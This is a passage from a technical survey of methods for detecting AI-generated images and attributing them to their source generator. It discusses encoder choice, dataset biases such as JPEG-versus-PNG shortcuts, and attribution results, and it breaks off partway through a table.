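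On the 100 artworks from the internet, the hybrid detector with BLIP captions was 69% accurate, compared with 71% for the image-only detector. Real captions would pose another difficulty. COCO's captions describe what is in the picture, but people often post photographs with a joke or comment that describes very little of it. Anyone trying to deceive can also attach a misleading caption.

### Newer encoders

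The main detectors of 2025 and 2026 that build on pretrained features decide from the image alone, and much of their improvement comes from better encoders. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, repeated the UnivFD recipe with several of them. They kept each encoder frozen and trained one linear layer on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and photographs from GenImage. Accuracy is the average over GenImage's eight generators:

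| Encoder | Year | Learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (UnivFD) | 2021 | Images and captions | 81.7% |
| MetaCLIP | 2023 | Images and captions | 76.6% |
| DINOv2 | 2023 | Images only | 85.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | Images and captions | 94.5% |
| Perception Encoder | 2025 | Images and captions | 93.8% |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 2025 | Images and captions | 89.2% |
| DINOv3 | 2025 | Images only | 96.4% |

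The DINO encoders learn without captions, by giving similar features to altered views of the same picture, such as different crops.

Researchers disagree about which kind of encoder is best. In *SSAFE*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) plotted the features of photographs and of images from more than 28 generators. Real and fake images formed separate groups in the Perception Encoder's features but overlapped in DINOv3's. Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained the same classifier on several frozen encoders and tested it on five unseen generators. The average AUC was 98.8% with DINOv3 and 88.1% with CLIP.

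These findings are compatible, because a plot reduces hundreds of features to two dimensions and can hide a difference that a classifier would find. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also compared DINOv3 only with older caption-trained encoders, not with the Perception Encoder. Model size affects the results too. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) tested frozen versions of DINOv3 on ten generators. The average AUC rose from 89.6% for a small transformer to 94.1% for a larger one and 98.8% for the largest, which has 7 billion weights. Lee and colleagues made their plot with the middle-sized version.

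### Why frozen features may transfer

Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the AI-generated images in the encoders' training data. The web contained few such images when OpenAI collected the data for CLIP, but from 2023 the number of indexed pages from two large AI art sites grew rapidly. An encoder trained on recent web data has probably processed many generated images, some with captions that identify them.

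To test this, they compared the features of AI images with those of words and phrases, without training any classifier. On three collections of images from the internet, MetaCLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder placed the AI images closest to "AI generated". CLIP's closest matches were terms such as "modern design" and "portrait".

DINOv3 has no text encoder, so Zhou and colleagues compared two versions with the same architecture, one trained on 1.6 billion web images and the other on 493 million satellite images. With a linear layer on top, the web version detected 89.5% of the fakes in Chameleon, a collection of realistic AI images from online communities, while the satellite version detected 12.1%. Zhou and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the web version's features work because its training data included AI images. But the satellite version's training data also lacked ordinary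 photographs of people, rooms and animals, which could explain its low detection rate just as well.

Other evidence suggests that an encoder can work without such exposure. CLIP came out before GLIDE and Latent Diffusion, yet its features greatly improved detection of their images. SigLIP 2 was trained on a collection assembled in 2022 and did not associate fakes with "AI generated", but a linear layer on its features was slightly more accurate on GenImage than one on the Perception Encoder's. Exposure may still help, particularly with images from the internet, on which SigLIP 2 was less accurate than the Perception Encoder.

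Cozzolino and colleagues tested whether the detector responds to traces of the diffusion process itself. They took 1,000 COCO photographs, partly converted each one into noise with the inversion procedure also used in DIRE, and had Stable Diffusion turn the result back into an image. Stopping the inversion early gives a copy that shows the same scene but has gone through the diffusion process. As the inversion went further, the detector's average score rose above 0.5 well before the copies differed noticeably from the photographs, so the detector cannot have relied on impossible objects or other mistakes in the content.

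They next combined the coarse detail of each photograph with the fine detail of its copy, and the reverse. The detector's score depended mostly on the coarse detail. This is partly because the detector shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which discards the finest detail of a 512-pixel image before the encoder processes it. But the shrinking cannot explain why restoring only the photograph's coarsest detail was enough to change the verdict from fake to real. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) also suggests that DINOv3 relies on broad, coherent structure.

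A last measurement concerned how much the images vary. Cozzolino and colleagues divided the latent codes into small blocks and calculated the effective dimensionality:

ED = exp(−Σ p_j · ln p_j)

Here p_j is the share of the variation that lies in direction j. With four directions, ED is 4 if the shares are equal, and about 1.2 if one direction has 97% of the variation and the others have 1% each. ED fell as the photographs went through more of the diffusion process, so the copies varied in fewer ways than the originals. This loss of variety could be the source of the traces, but the experiment does not show that the detector responds to it.

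The account also fits a result from Zhou and colleagues, who passed photographs through the autoencoders of three Stable Diffusion models without running diffusion. The linear layer on DINOv3 flagged at most 8% of the reconstructed photographs. Mandelli and colleagues had found that the autoencoder alone can create spectral peaks, so these detectors must make little use of such peaks. That makes them less vulnerable to compression, which removes fine traces.

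Cozzolino and colleagues also tested PixelDiT and Scale-RAE, two generators that appeared after DINOv3. The largest DINOv3 model had an AUC of 100% on both, even though PixelDiT has no autoencoder. DINOv3 cannot have memorised images from these generators, but it could have learned about traces they share with older models, so the result does not rule out that exposure to generated images played a role. The experiments with partial inversion covered only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, and the origin of the traces is still unknown.

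### Choosing training images and placing the boundary

With a frozen encoder, the remaining choices are the training images and the rule that separates the two classes. Lee and colleagues concentrated on the images. Their method, SSAFE, uses the Perception Encoder and a linear layer, and selects training fakes that cover many kinds of generator:

1. Compute the features of a sample of images from each generator.
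2. Measure the distance between every two generators as E k(f, f′) + E k(h, h′) − 2E k(f, h), where f and f′ are features of images from one generator, h and h′ are features from the other, and k measures similarity. The distance is zero if the two sets of features have the same distribution.
3. Group generators that are close together.
4. Keep the most dissimilar generators from each group and sample images from them.

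The selection reduced a pool of 50,000 images from 28 combinations of generator and subject to 10,000 images from eight. On the paper's own test set, accuracy was slightly higher with the selected images (96.4%) than with the same number of images from randomly chosen generators (94.9%) or with the whole pool (96.0%).

The photographs in the training set mattered more. When the pool's real images came only from older collections such as LSUN and ImageNet, the detector caught 99.5% of the fakes in a set of social media images but also flagged 58% of the real photographs as fake. Lee and colleagues therefore added 5,000 recent, high-quality photographs to the pool.

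Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, changed the rule instead. They scaled each image's Perception Encoder features to length 1, which made the image a point on a sphere, and compared the average position of photographs with that of fakes in each of 1,000 subject classes. The direction of the shift from photographs to fakes was partly similar in every class. The rest of the shift depended on the subject, and was more alike for two kinds of bird than for a bird and a vehicle.

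Their detector therefore has 16 pairs of reference points, or prototypes, one real and one fake for each of 16 broad types of image. It calculates:

s(x) = Σ_i g_i · [angle(z, r_i) − angle(z, f_i)]

Here z is the position of the image after a small learned adjustment, r_i and f_i are the real and fake prototypes of type i, and g_i is a weight that is larger if the image resembles that type. The image counts as fake if s is zero or more. For example, an image might have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for two types. For the first type, it lies 50° from the real prototype and 44° from the fake one. For the second, the angles are 60° and 64°. The score is 0.7 × 6° + 0.3 × (−4°) = 3°, so the image counts as fake.

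Guo and colleagues compared three rules on the same features, averaging the results over seven benchmarks:

| Rule | Accuracy | Average precision | Photographs labelled real | Fakes labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 88.1% | 99.0% | 77.4% | 98.8% |
| Small neural network | 88.3% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 99.4% |
| Prototypes | 97.2% | 99.7% | 96.4% | 98.0% |

The prototypes raised accuracy by nine points but hardly improved the ranking of the images, which was already almost perfect. They helped by better placing the boundary between real and generated images, which matters because a misplaced threshold has repeatedly caused detectors to fail on unseen generators.

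The placement is also sensitive to the number of prototypes. On Chameleon, accuracy was 96.1% with 16 pairs of prototypes but 73.9% with 64 pairs, while average precision stayed above 99% with both. The final detector uses the settings that worked best on Chameleon, one of the seven benchmarks in the table. The gain might therefore be smaller on images from a new source.

### Adjusting the encoder

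Ojha and colleagues found that training the whole encoder destroys its ability to generalize. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a milder form of training. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices. If W is 1,000 × 1,000, B is 1,000 × 4 and A is 4 × 1,000, LoRA trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

The evidence on LoRA looks contradictory. Zhou and colleagues found that it lowered DINOv3's accuracy on Chameleon from 91.4% to 80.3%, and to 71.8% with larger LoRA matrices. Cozzolino and colleagues found that it raised DINOv3's average AUC on ten generators from 98.8% to 99.5%. The different measures may explain part of this, since LoRA could lower accuracy by shifting the scores relative to the threshold without changing their order, which is all that AUC depends on.

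The length of training probably matters too. Giakoumoglou and colleagues applied LoRA to DINOv3 in their detector, FOX, and compared several ways of deciding when to stop. The table gives AUCs on validation images from the training collection and on GenImage:

| Version of DINOv3 | Training collection | GenImage |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| LoRA for one full pass through the data | 99.9% | 97.6% |
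| LoRA, stopped at the best result on the training collection | 99.9% | 95.0% |
| LoRA, stopped at the best result on Chameleon | 99.9% | 99.7% |

All three LoRA versions look equally good on images like those in training, so the encoder's loss of generality shows up only on images from an independent source. Chameleon was used as that source while FOX was being developed, so FOX's AUC of 97.2% on Chameleon is not an independent test result.

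FOX can also generate a written explanation of its verdict. Giakoumoglou and colleagues train the detector first and then freeze it, so that training the explanation component cannot change its decisions. A separate module converts the detector's features into guidance for a small language model, which also receives the image and the verdict and describes the evidence. When they trained detection and explanation together, the average AUC on unseen generators fell from 97.4% to 93.4%.

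The language model receives the verdict on whether the image is fake before it writes the explanation, so the explanation doesn't show how the detector reached its decision. The model could also write a plausible justification for a wrong verdict.

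## How training and test data inflate accuracy

A detector can score well on a benchmark without having learned to recognise generated images. The photographs and fakes in a data set usually come from different sources, so they can differ in file format, size and subject. A detector that learns one of these differences, known as a shortcut, will do well on test images collected in the same way and may fail on others.

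### File format as a shortcut

The most common difference is that the photographs are JPEGs and the fakes are PNGs. JPEG compression discards some detail to save space, while PNG compression preserves every pixel value.

A network can learn to tell JPEG images from PNG images even if it receives only the decoded pixels. JPEG represents each 8-by-8 block of pixels as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 10, strengths of 23 and 37 become 20 and 40. After decoding, the strengths still lie close to multiples of 10, a regular pattern that PNG images lack.

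Suppose that a made-up training set contains only JPEG photographs and PNG fakes. One detector learns the rule "PNG means fake", and another learns real traces of generation. Both then classify 2,000 test images:

| Test images | Number | Format rule: correct | Trace detector: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG photographs | 500 | 500 | 450 |
| PNG photographs | 500 | 0 | 450 |
| JPEG fakes | 500 | 0 | 300 |
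| PNG fakes | 500 | 500 | 400 |

The format rule is 100% accurate and the trace detector is 85% accurate on JPEG photographs and PNG fakes, the combination used in training. With the formats swapped, their accuracies fall to 0% and 75%. Over all 2,000 images, they are 50% and 80%.

A researcher who tested only the first combination would pick the useless detector. The AUC would not reveal the problem, because it would also be 100%. Training tends to produce the same detector because it adjusts the network to reduce errors on the training images, and the format rule makes no errors on those images.

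### The biases in GenImage

In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) compared six data sets, including those used for DIRE and the detectors of Ojha and colleagues. In five of them, the photographs are JPEGs and the fakes are PNGs. The sixth, from Wang and colleagues, stores everything as PNG, but most of its photographs were converted from JPEGs.

The experiments used GenImage, which has a separate part for each of its eight generators. Each part contains about as many photographs as fakes. In the standard cross-generator test, a detector trains on one part and then classifies images from all eight.

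GenImage controls subject matter fairly well, because the fakes depict ImageNet's categories, but it does not control compression or size. Most of the photographs are JPEGs of quality 96, in many shapes and sizes. The fakes are square PNGs, 128 pixels a side for BigGAN, 256 for ADM, GLIDE and VQDM, 512 for Wukong and both versions of Stable Diffusion, and 1,024 for Midjourney. A ResNet-50 was almost perfect on the generator it had trained on but much worse on most others, and it tended to do better on those with a similar image size.

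Compressing the test images at JPEG quality 95, a barely visible change, reduced average accuracy to 53.9%. The detectors still labelled photographs correctly but missed most of the fakes. On its own, this result could mean either that the detectors had learned to recognise JPEGs or that compression had destroyed the generators' traces.

Grommelt and colleagues therefore repeated the test with photographs only, using uncompressed faces from FFHQ. A detector trained on the Midjourney part labelled 80.5% of them as real before compression, 94.8% after compression at quality 95, and 100% at quality 60. These photographs had no traces of generation to lose, so the detector must have been using compression itself as a sign that an image was real.

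A detector can also use an image's size to tell photographs from fakes. The network receives every image at 224 by 224 pixels, and shrinking a 450-pixel photograph that far removes more detail than shrinking a 256-pixel fake. The detector trained on BigGAN classified most photographs correctly but had trouble with those between 100 and 150 pixels on one side, close to the 128 pixels of BigGAN's images. The Midjourney detector was weaker on large photographs.

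### Accuracy after removing the biases

To remove the compression bias, Grommelt and colleagues trained new detectors only on photographs of JPEG quality 96 and on fakes that they had compressed at the same quality. These detectors coped better with further compression:

| Compression of the test images | Trained on original GenImage | Trained on quality 96 only |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
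| Quality 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| Quality 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

They then matched size as well, by pairing photographs of roughly 450 to 550 pixels a side with fakes from the three 512-pixel generators. They used equal numbers of real and fake images in each subject category. This reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy over all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a type of transformer.

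The gain is probably larger than these figures suggest, because the original detectors were tested on uncompressed fakes, where the format shortcut could help them, while the new detectors were tested on fakes compressed at quality 96. The comparison does not show how much each bias contributed, since the new training set matched compression, size and subject category together, and the researchers also changed how they cropped the images. Matching compression alone had improved accuracy on other generators only slightly.

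The original accuracy was surprisingly low, since every part of GenImage offers the same format shortcut. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that the detectors did more than separate compressed from uncompressed images. Diffusion models trained on JPEGs imitate JPEG patterns, so a detector may learn to tell real compression from one generator's imitation of it, which would transfer poorly to other generators.

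The size bias inflated some of the results. After the researchers removed it, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 percentage points on Wukong, whose images are the same size as Stable Diffusion's.

### Reconstruction-based detectors

The difference images that DIRE classifies contained the same shortcut. While working on AEROBLADE, Ricker and colleagues found that DIRE's published difference images were JPEGs for photographs and PNGs for fakes.

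They tested the effect on 1,000 difference images, all from ADM fakes. They saved half as JPEGs of quality 95, pretending these came from photographs, and the other half as PNGs. The DIRE classifier labelled the JPEG set real. Since both sets came from the same generator, only the file format could explain the difference. DIRE's near-perfect published accuracy is therefore poor evidence that reconstruction error separates photographs from fakes.

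DIRE also did badly in later tests that controlled for format. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) compressed GenImage's fakes to match its photographs and reported a balanced accuracy of 47.3% for DIRE. Its balanced accuracy was also about 50% on every generator tested from Synthbuster, a benchmark without compressed images. The copy of DIRE used in these tests had been trained only on images of bedrooms, so unfamiliar subjects probably also lowered its accuracy.

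The shortcut also affects reconstruction methods that need no training. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that heavy JPEG compression appeared to improve one such detector on GenImage, raising its AUC by 2.2 percentage points. The photographs were already JPEGs, so further compression affected them less than the fakes. First compressing every image at JPEG quality 95 halved the apparent gain, and almost all of what remained came from BigGAN. With this step, the AUC of a second version of the detector fell under further compression, as expected, from 83.5% to 77.5%.

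### Matching compression

The simplest remedy is to compress real and fake images the same way, as Corvi and colleagues did in their second test of GAN-trained detectors. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes compressing all fakes in GenImage at quality 96 as established practice.

However, compressing only the fakes can leave a difference between the classes. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector that achieved a seemingly perfect score mostly by recognising formats. The researchers had re-encoded the fakes but not the real images, which still carried traces of an earlier encoding. When they tested the detector on fakes in their original format, its median estimated probability that an image was fake was 0.0004. After they trained it with the same final encoding for both classes, the median was 0.9999.

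*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes a stricter version that saves every image with the same software and JPEG quantization tables. This removes differences in the last compression, though a photograph may still contain traces of an earlier compression.

Random JPEG compression during training, which Wang and colleagues introduced, is only a partial remedy. Grommelt and colleagues point out that it makes the quality ranges of photographs and fakes overlap more but does not make them equal. It also compresses many photographs twice and the fakes only once.

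A high average AUC can hide how much a detector still depends on image format. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) tested different pairings of photograph format and fake format. For a linear layer on frozen Perception Encoder features, the AUC on the worst pairing was 57.5%. Training with matched JPEG settings raised it to 77.1%, but the average AUC over the paper's 24 ordinary test sets stayed at about 95%. Even with matched training images, the same encoder fine-tuned with LoRA reached an AUC of only 59.1% on the worst pairing.

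### Pairing each photograph with its own fake

Another remedy, which DRCT already used, is to make each training fake from a particular photograph, so that both have the same subject, composition and size. Guillaro and colleagues developed the idea further in a detector called B-Free:

1. They took 51,517 photographs from COCO and cropped each to a large central square.
2. They gave each photograph to Stable Diffusion 2.1's inpainting model, which normally replaces a marked area of an image. With no area marked, the model regenerates the whole picture with the same content.
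3. They also had the model replace an object in each photograph, once with another of the same category and once with something from a different category.
4. For each of these three fakes, they made a second version with the photograph's original background pixels restored. This gave six fakes per photograph, or 309,102 in all.
5. They trained a DINOv2 network on 504-by-504-pixel crops, without resizing.

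The controlled comparison trained the same network on different sets of fake images. The averages cover ten test sets, seven with images from individual generators and three with images from social media. Accuracy is balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

| Training fakes | Average AUC | Average accuracy | Accuracy on DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from the photographs' descriptions | 93.5% | 61.9% | 50.1% |
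| Photographs passed through the autoencoder | 94.6% | 80.7% | 52.2% |
| Photographs regenerated by diffusion | 94.7% | 81.4% | 58.1% |
| Regenerated, plus same-category objects | 98.0% | 92.2% | 77.8% |
| Also with different-category objects | 99.0% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
| Also with added noise, rescaling and other changes | 99.3% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The largest gain in average accuracy came from replacing fakes generated from descriptions with direct copies of the photographs. The AUC hardly changed, so the main effect was to make the fixed threshold work on unseen generators. This step does not isolate the effect of subject matter, because the fakes in the first row already roughly match the photographs' subjects, and a direct copy also has the composition and size of its photograph, and probably some of its compression pattern.

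Training on photographs regenerated by diffusion, instead of only passed through the autoencoder, added less than one point. When the training set also included objects replaced with others of the same category, diffusion reached 92.2% and the autoencoder 83.9%. Guillaro and colleagues found that diffusion changes even the coarsest detail, so it gives the detector more kinds of evidence to learn from.

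Training the same network on D³, a public collection of about 8 million fake images from four generators, gave an average AUC of 99.0% and an accuracy of 87.5%. B-Free without its last set of alterations had the same AUC but an accuracy of 95.2%. The smaller paired set therefore gave a better threshold, but it did not rank fake images above real ones any more reliably.

### Aligning the fine detail

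*Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2025) argues that a detector can still learn a shortcut when the fake images are direct copies of real photographs made by an autoencoder. JPEG compression removes fine detail from the photograph, and the autoencoder adds new fine detail to the copy, so the detector can learn that sharper images are fake. An existing frequency-based detector recognised 93% of such copies, but far fewer after the researchers removed a small share of the highest frequencies.

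Their method, Dual Data Alignment (DDA), makes the copy more similar to the photograph in three steps:

1. Pass the photograph through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1.
2. Describe both images as sums of waves, and replace the copy's highest frequencies with those of the photograph.
3. Mix the two images pixel by pixel:

x_mix = r · x_real + (1 − r) · x_syn

Here x_syn is the result of step 2, and r is a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum. If a pixel is 100 in the photograph and 110 in the copy, and r is 0.3, the mixed value is 107. The mixed image still counts as fake in training, so the detector has to rely on whatever traces of the autoencoder remain.

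Chen and colleagues trained the same DINOv2 network with and without steps 2 and 3, using the same autoencoder:

| Test set | Autoencoder copy only | With DDA |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage, fakes at JPEG quality 96 | 86.2% | 95.5% |
| DRCT-2M | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| Synthbuster | 85.2% | 94.6% |
| EvalGEN | 84.2% | 94.0% |

This isolates the combined effect of the two alignment steps. EvalGEN contains no photographs, so its figures measure recall, not false positives. But on a separate set of COCO photographs, the false-positive rate fell from 5.6% to 3.2%, so DDA did not become more accurate simply by flagging more images.

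The extra fine detail is less clearly just a bias. Li, Zhang and colleagues traced part of the power at the highest frequencies to the autoencoder's layers, which would make it a real sign of generation. DDA may therefore discard some valid evidence along with the shortcut. That could still be worthwhile, since compression and resizing destroy the finest detail most easily.

Accuracy also depended on the autoencoder, averaging 90.6% over seven test sets with the one from Stable Diffusion 2.1 but 79.6% with the one from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Combining copies from three autoencoders gave 89.3%, slightly less than the Stable Diffusion 2.1 autoencoder alone.

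### Training on thousands of generators

Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, relied on variety instead of close pairing. They collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators, most of which are variants of Stable Diffusion that hobbyists share on Hugging Face. They took about 400 images from each variant. For training, they added an equal number of real images from several existing collections.

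The main experiment fixed the training set at 100,000 images and varied the number of generators from 3 to 3,333, with ten random selections for each number. Performance rose steadily up to about 1,000 generators and then levelled off. Because the number of images stayed the same, the gain must have come from the variety of generators. All the training generators used latent diffusion, yet detection of images from GANs and pixel-based diffusion models also improved.

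In a second experiment, training on images from 1,000 random generators gave better results than training on the same number of images from ten popular ones. The difference was larger in accuracy than in average precision, so variety seems to help set the decision threshold. Using different kinds of generator also helped. A set of 774,000 images from 19 hand-picked generators, including GANs, worked about as well as 1.9 million images from the Hugging Face models, and the two sets together worked better than either alone.

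Park and Owens also found that it made little difference whether the real images came from the same collections as the captions used to generate the fakes. This need not contradict the case for pairing, because they matched whole collections, while the large gain for B-Free came from copying individual photographs instead of generating fakes from descriptions. Park and Owens also suggest that a very large training set may make pairing less important.

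These experiments also qualify Ojha and colleagues' case for keeping a pretrained encoder frozen. Park and Owens got better results by training the whole network on data far more varied than ProGAN images. B-Free's average accuracy was 95.2% after full training but 68.5% with a frozen encoder. The damage Ojha and colleagues observed after full training may therefore have come largely from a narrow training set.

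Cao and colleagues got more varied training images from a single generator. Their method, PROBE, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to produce realistic images that a detector mistakes for photographs, then trains the detector on those images. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose by 14.6 percentage points for a ResNet-50 and 6.5 points for a DINOv2 network.

### Better photographs instead of more images

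SSAFE's results suggest that the choice of real images can matter more than the size of the training set. Lee and colleagues trained their linear detector separately on four data sets. They tested each version on RealWorldBench, their own collection of smartphone photographs, recent web photographs and images from modern generators:

| Training set | Images | Photographs labelled real | Fakes labelled fake | AUC |
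|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGIBench | 288,000 | 65.6% | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| OpenFake, a sample | 50,000 | 29.7% | 94.9% | 87.5% |
| SSAFE, full pool | 50,000 | 96.8% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| SSAFE, selected images | 10,000 | 98.3% | 94.4% | 99.0% |

Testing a detector on photographs from the benchmark it was trained on can greatly overstate how well it recognises other photographs. Detectors trained on 5,000 to 100,000 OpenFake images correctly identified at least 99% of the benchmark's real images. But the detector trained on 50,000 images flagged about 70% of the photographs in RealWorldBench as fake.

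The last two rows give the most controlled comparison, because the selected images came from the full pool. Training on this fifth of the pool lowered recall by less than one point and slightly reduced false alarms. On AIGIBench's own test, the detector trained on the selected images reached 89.4% accuracy, compared with 88.5% when trained on the 288,000 images designed for that benchmark.

The first two rows differ from SSAFE's sets in both photographs and generators, so either or both could have caused the improvement. SSAFE's advantage on real photographs may also be partly specific to this test, because some of its training photographs came from Pexels, a stock photography site that also supplied photographs for RealWorldBench. Lee and colleagues kept the training and test images separate, but photographs from one site can share subjects, editing and compression.

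## Naming the source among known generators

In closed-set attribution, the image's source is on a known list. For GAN images, researchers identified the source either by comparing the image with stored fingerprints or by training a classifier with one label per source. Both methods worked well on unprocessed images. Few studies have tested these GAN-era attributors directly on diffusion images, and most studies of text-to-image models trained new classifiers instead.

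### Matching an image to a stored fingerprint

A fingerprint estimated by averaging residuals can serve as a reference for later images. Marra and colleagues took the residual R of each test image and measured its correlation with the fingerprint F of every known source:

corr(R, F) = Σ_i r_i · f_i

Here r_i and f_i are the values of R and F at pixel i, after subtracting each pattern's mean and scaling the pattern to length 1. Identical patterns give a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones give values near 0. For example, suppose a four-pixel residual has the values 3, −1, 1, −3. Its correlation is 0.89 with the fingerprint 1, −1, 1, −1 and 0.45 with the fingerprint 1, 1, −1, −1, so the first source is the better match.

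The main test had 22 sources: two Nikon cameras and 20 GANs of three architectures. For each source, 512 images supplied the fingerprint and 488 others were for testing. Choosing the closest fingerprint identified the right source for 90.3% of the test images, compared with 4.5% by chance. Light JPEG compression of the GAN images lowered this only to 90.1%.

Most of the confusion involved two of the five StarGAN sources, which were the same network with different settings. Residuals also correlated weakly with the fingerprints of other GANs of the same architecture. The fingerprint therefore seems to depend partly on the architecture and partly on the individual trained network.

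### Training a classifier on GAN images

Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, replaced the fixed formula with a convolutional network that learns the differences between sources. It had to separate real photographs from the images of four GANs, with 100,000 training images per source. They also tested the fingerprint method on the same images:

| Method | Faces | Bedrooms |
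|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour on raw pixels | 28.0% | 36.3% |
| Stored fingerprints | 86.6% | 67.8% |
| Trained classifier | 99.4% | 98.6% |

A harder test used ten copies of ProGAN trained on the same photographs, differing only in the random numbers that set their initial weights. The classifier still correctly labelled 99.1% of the face images, either as real or as the output of a particular copy. Two copies that started from the same random numbers were indistinguishable, as expected. A GAN fingerprint can therefore identify a particular trained network, not just its design.

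But the classifier's accuracy on the ProGAN faces fell to 8.8% after JPEG compression at qualities between 10 and 75, close to the 9% expected by chance with eleven possible answers. Random noise had nearly the same effect. Fine-tuning the classifier on damaged images raised accuracy to 88.0% for compression and 93.0% for noise, but only to 72.6% for random combinations of five kinds of damage. This remedy also requires the investigator to know roughly what has happened to the image.

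*RepMix* (2022) reports that earlier GAN attributors also generalised poorly beyond a single kind of subject, such as faces, even when trained on several kinds. Its method reached 82% on a more varied benchmark, where the task was to name the GAN's architecture rather than the individual trained network.

### GAN-era methods on diffusion images

A classifier trained on four GANs can't identify Stable Diffusion as a source, because Stable Diffusion isn't one of its possible outputs. Testing whether the same method works on diffusion models requires retraining the classifier on their images. The fingerprint method would be easier to extend, since it needs only a new averaged residual for each new source, but published tests of it on text-to-image models are hard to find.

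In *ManiFPT*, Song, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2024) came closest to a direct test. They assembled four collections of images from GANs, diffusion models and two other kinds of generator, and retrained several older methods on each. Yu and colleagues' classifier reached only 60.5% to 62.0%. None of the generators took a text prompt, although two of the collections included a version of Latent Diffusion.

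The larger number of sources cannot fully explain the drop from 99%, since the same classifier had separated eleven sources almost perfectly. The result also doesn't show that diffusion images caused the drop. On one collection of celebrity faces, all eight older methods scored between 60.6% and 63.1%, even though one counts over- and underexposed pixels and others are deep networks. Something about the data or the training probably limited all of them.

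Song and colleagues did somewhat better by finding the real training photograph closest to each generated image, subtracting it, and classifying the difference. The best version for each collection reached between 64.8% and 74.7%. *Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models* (Song and Itti, 2025) later refined the method's distance measure and extended the comparison to text-to-image models.

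### Four sources, with and without prompts

Sha and colleagues built an early attributor for text-to-image models as part of DE-FAKE. It classified each image as a real photograph or the output of Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion or GLIDE, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. As in their work on detection, one version was a ResNet-18 that received only the image, and a hybrid version used CLIP features of both image and prompt. They trained both on 20,000 images per source, generating the synthetic images from COCO captions.

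| Attributor | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| Hybrid with true prompts | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| Hybrid with generated captions | 90.3% | 89.2% |

These figures come from the paper's results. Its introduction gives lower ones, 81.5%, 88.0% and 85.0%, but the order is the same.

The hybrid kept more than half of its gain on COCO when it used generated captions. As in detection, some of the gain may come from replacing the ResNet-18 with CLIP.

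Image size may also have made the task easier. The Stable Diffusion images were 512 pixels a side, while those from Latent Diffusion and GLIDE were 256, and most COCO photographs have other dimensions. An attributor that used only the original size and guessed between Latent Diffusion and GLIDE would be right 75% of the time. As with GenImage, resizing every image to the same input size does not necessarily remove this clue.

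### Twelve text-to-image generators

In *Detecting Image Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models in RGB and Beyond*, Xu, Zhang and Shi (2024) used a longer and more difficult list of generators. It included three versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and 3, Midjourney 5.2 and 6, and several other models. One model, LCM, appeared twice, once with two denoising steps and once with four. Real photographs were a thirteenth class, so random guessing would be correct 7.7% of the time.

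Half of the prompts were COCO captions and half were imaginative or surreal descriptions written by GPT-4. Each class had 3,200 training images and 450 test images. The researchers compared EfficientFormer, a small transformer trained from scratch, with classifiers built on CLIP and DINOv2:

| Network | Image only | Image and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientFormer, trained from scratch | 90.0% | 91.0% |
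| Frozen CLIP, linear layer | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| Frozen CLIP, small neural network | 73.1% | 74.2% |
| Frozen DINOv2, linear layer | 67.7% | 69.4% |
| Frozen DINOv2, small neural network | 71.3% | 73.1% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, linear layer | 95.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, linear layer | 96.7% | not tested |

Frozen encoders were much worse at attribution than a network trained from scratch, although they had been very useful for detecting images from unseen generators. A detector for unseen generators needs features that many generators share, while a closed-set attributor needs features that distinguish each known generator from the others. Fine-tuning lets the encoder learn these distinguishing features. It can also make the encoder less general, but that does no harm when every test image comes from a known source.

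The comparison also isolates the benefit of the prompt better than DE-FAKE does, because each row uses the same network with and without text. Adding the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.8 points. Even this small gain may not depend on how the prompt relates to the image. All the real photographs had COCO captions, so a surreal prompt alone was enough to rule out "real".

Naming the source is very hard for people. One of the researchers, who had long experience with AI images, named the correct source for 37.2% of 650 images.

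### Versions, settings and seeds

The attributor mostly confused models within the same family. Xu and colleagues single out Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, Midjourney 5.2 and 6, and the two settings of LCM. However, the attributor confused DALL-E 3 with Midjourney more often than with DALL-E 2. The researchers attribute this to the change from pixel-based diffusion in DALL-E 2 to latent diffusion in DALL-E 3.

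They also trained separate classifiers to recognise how a single model had been used:

| Question | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5? | 30.2% | 20% |
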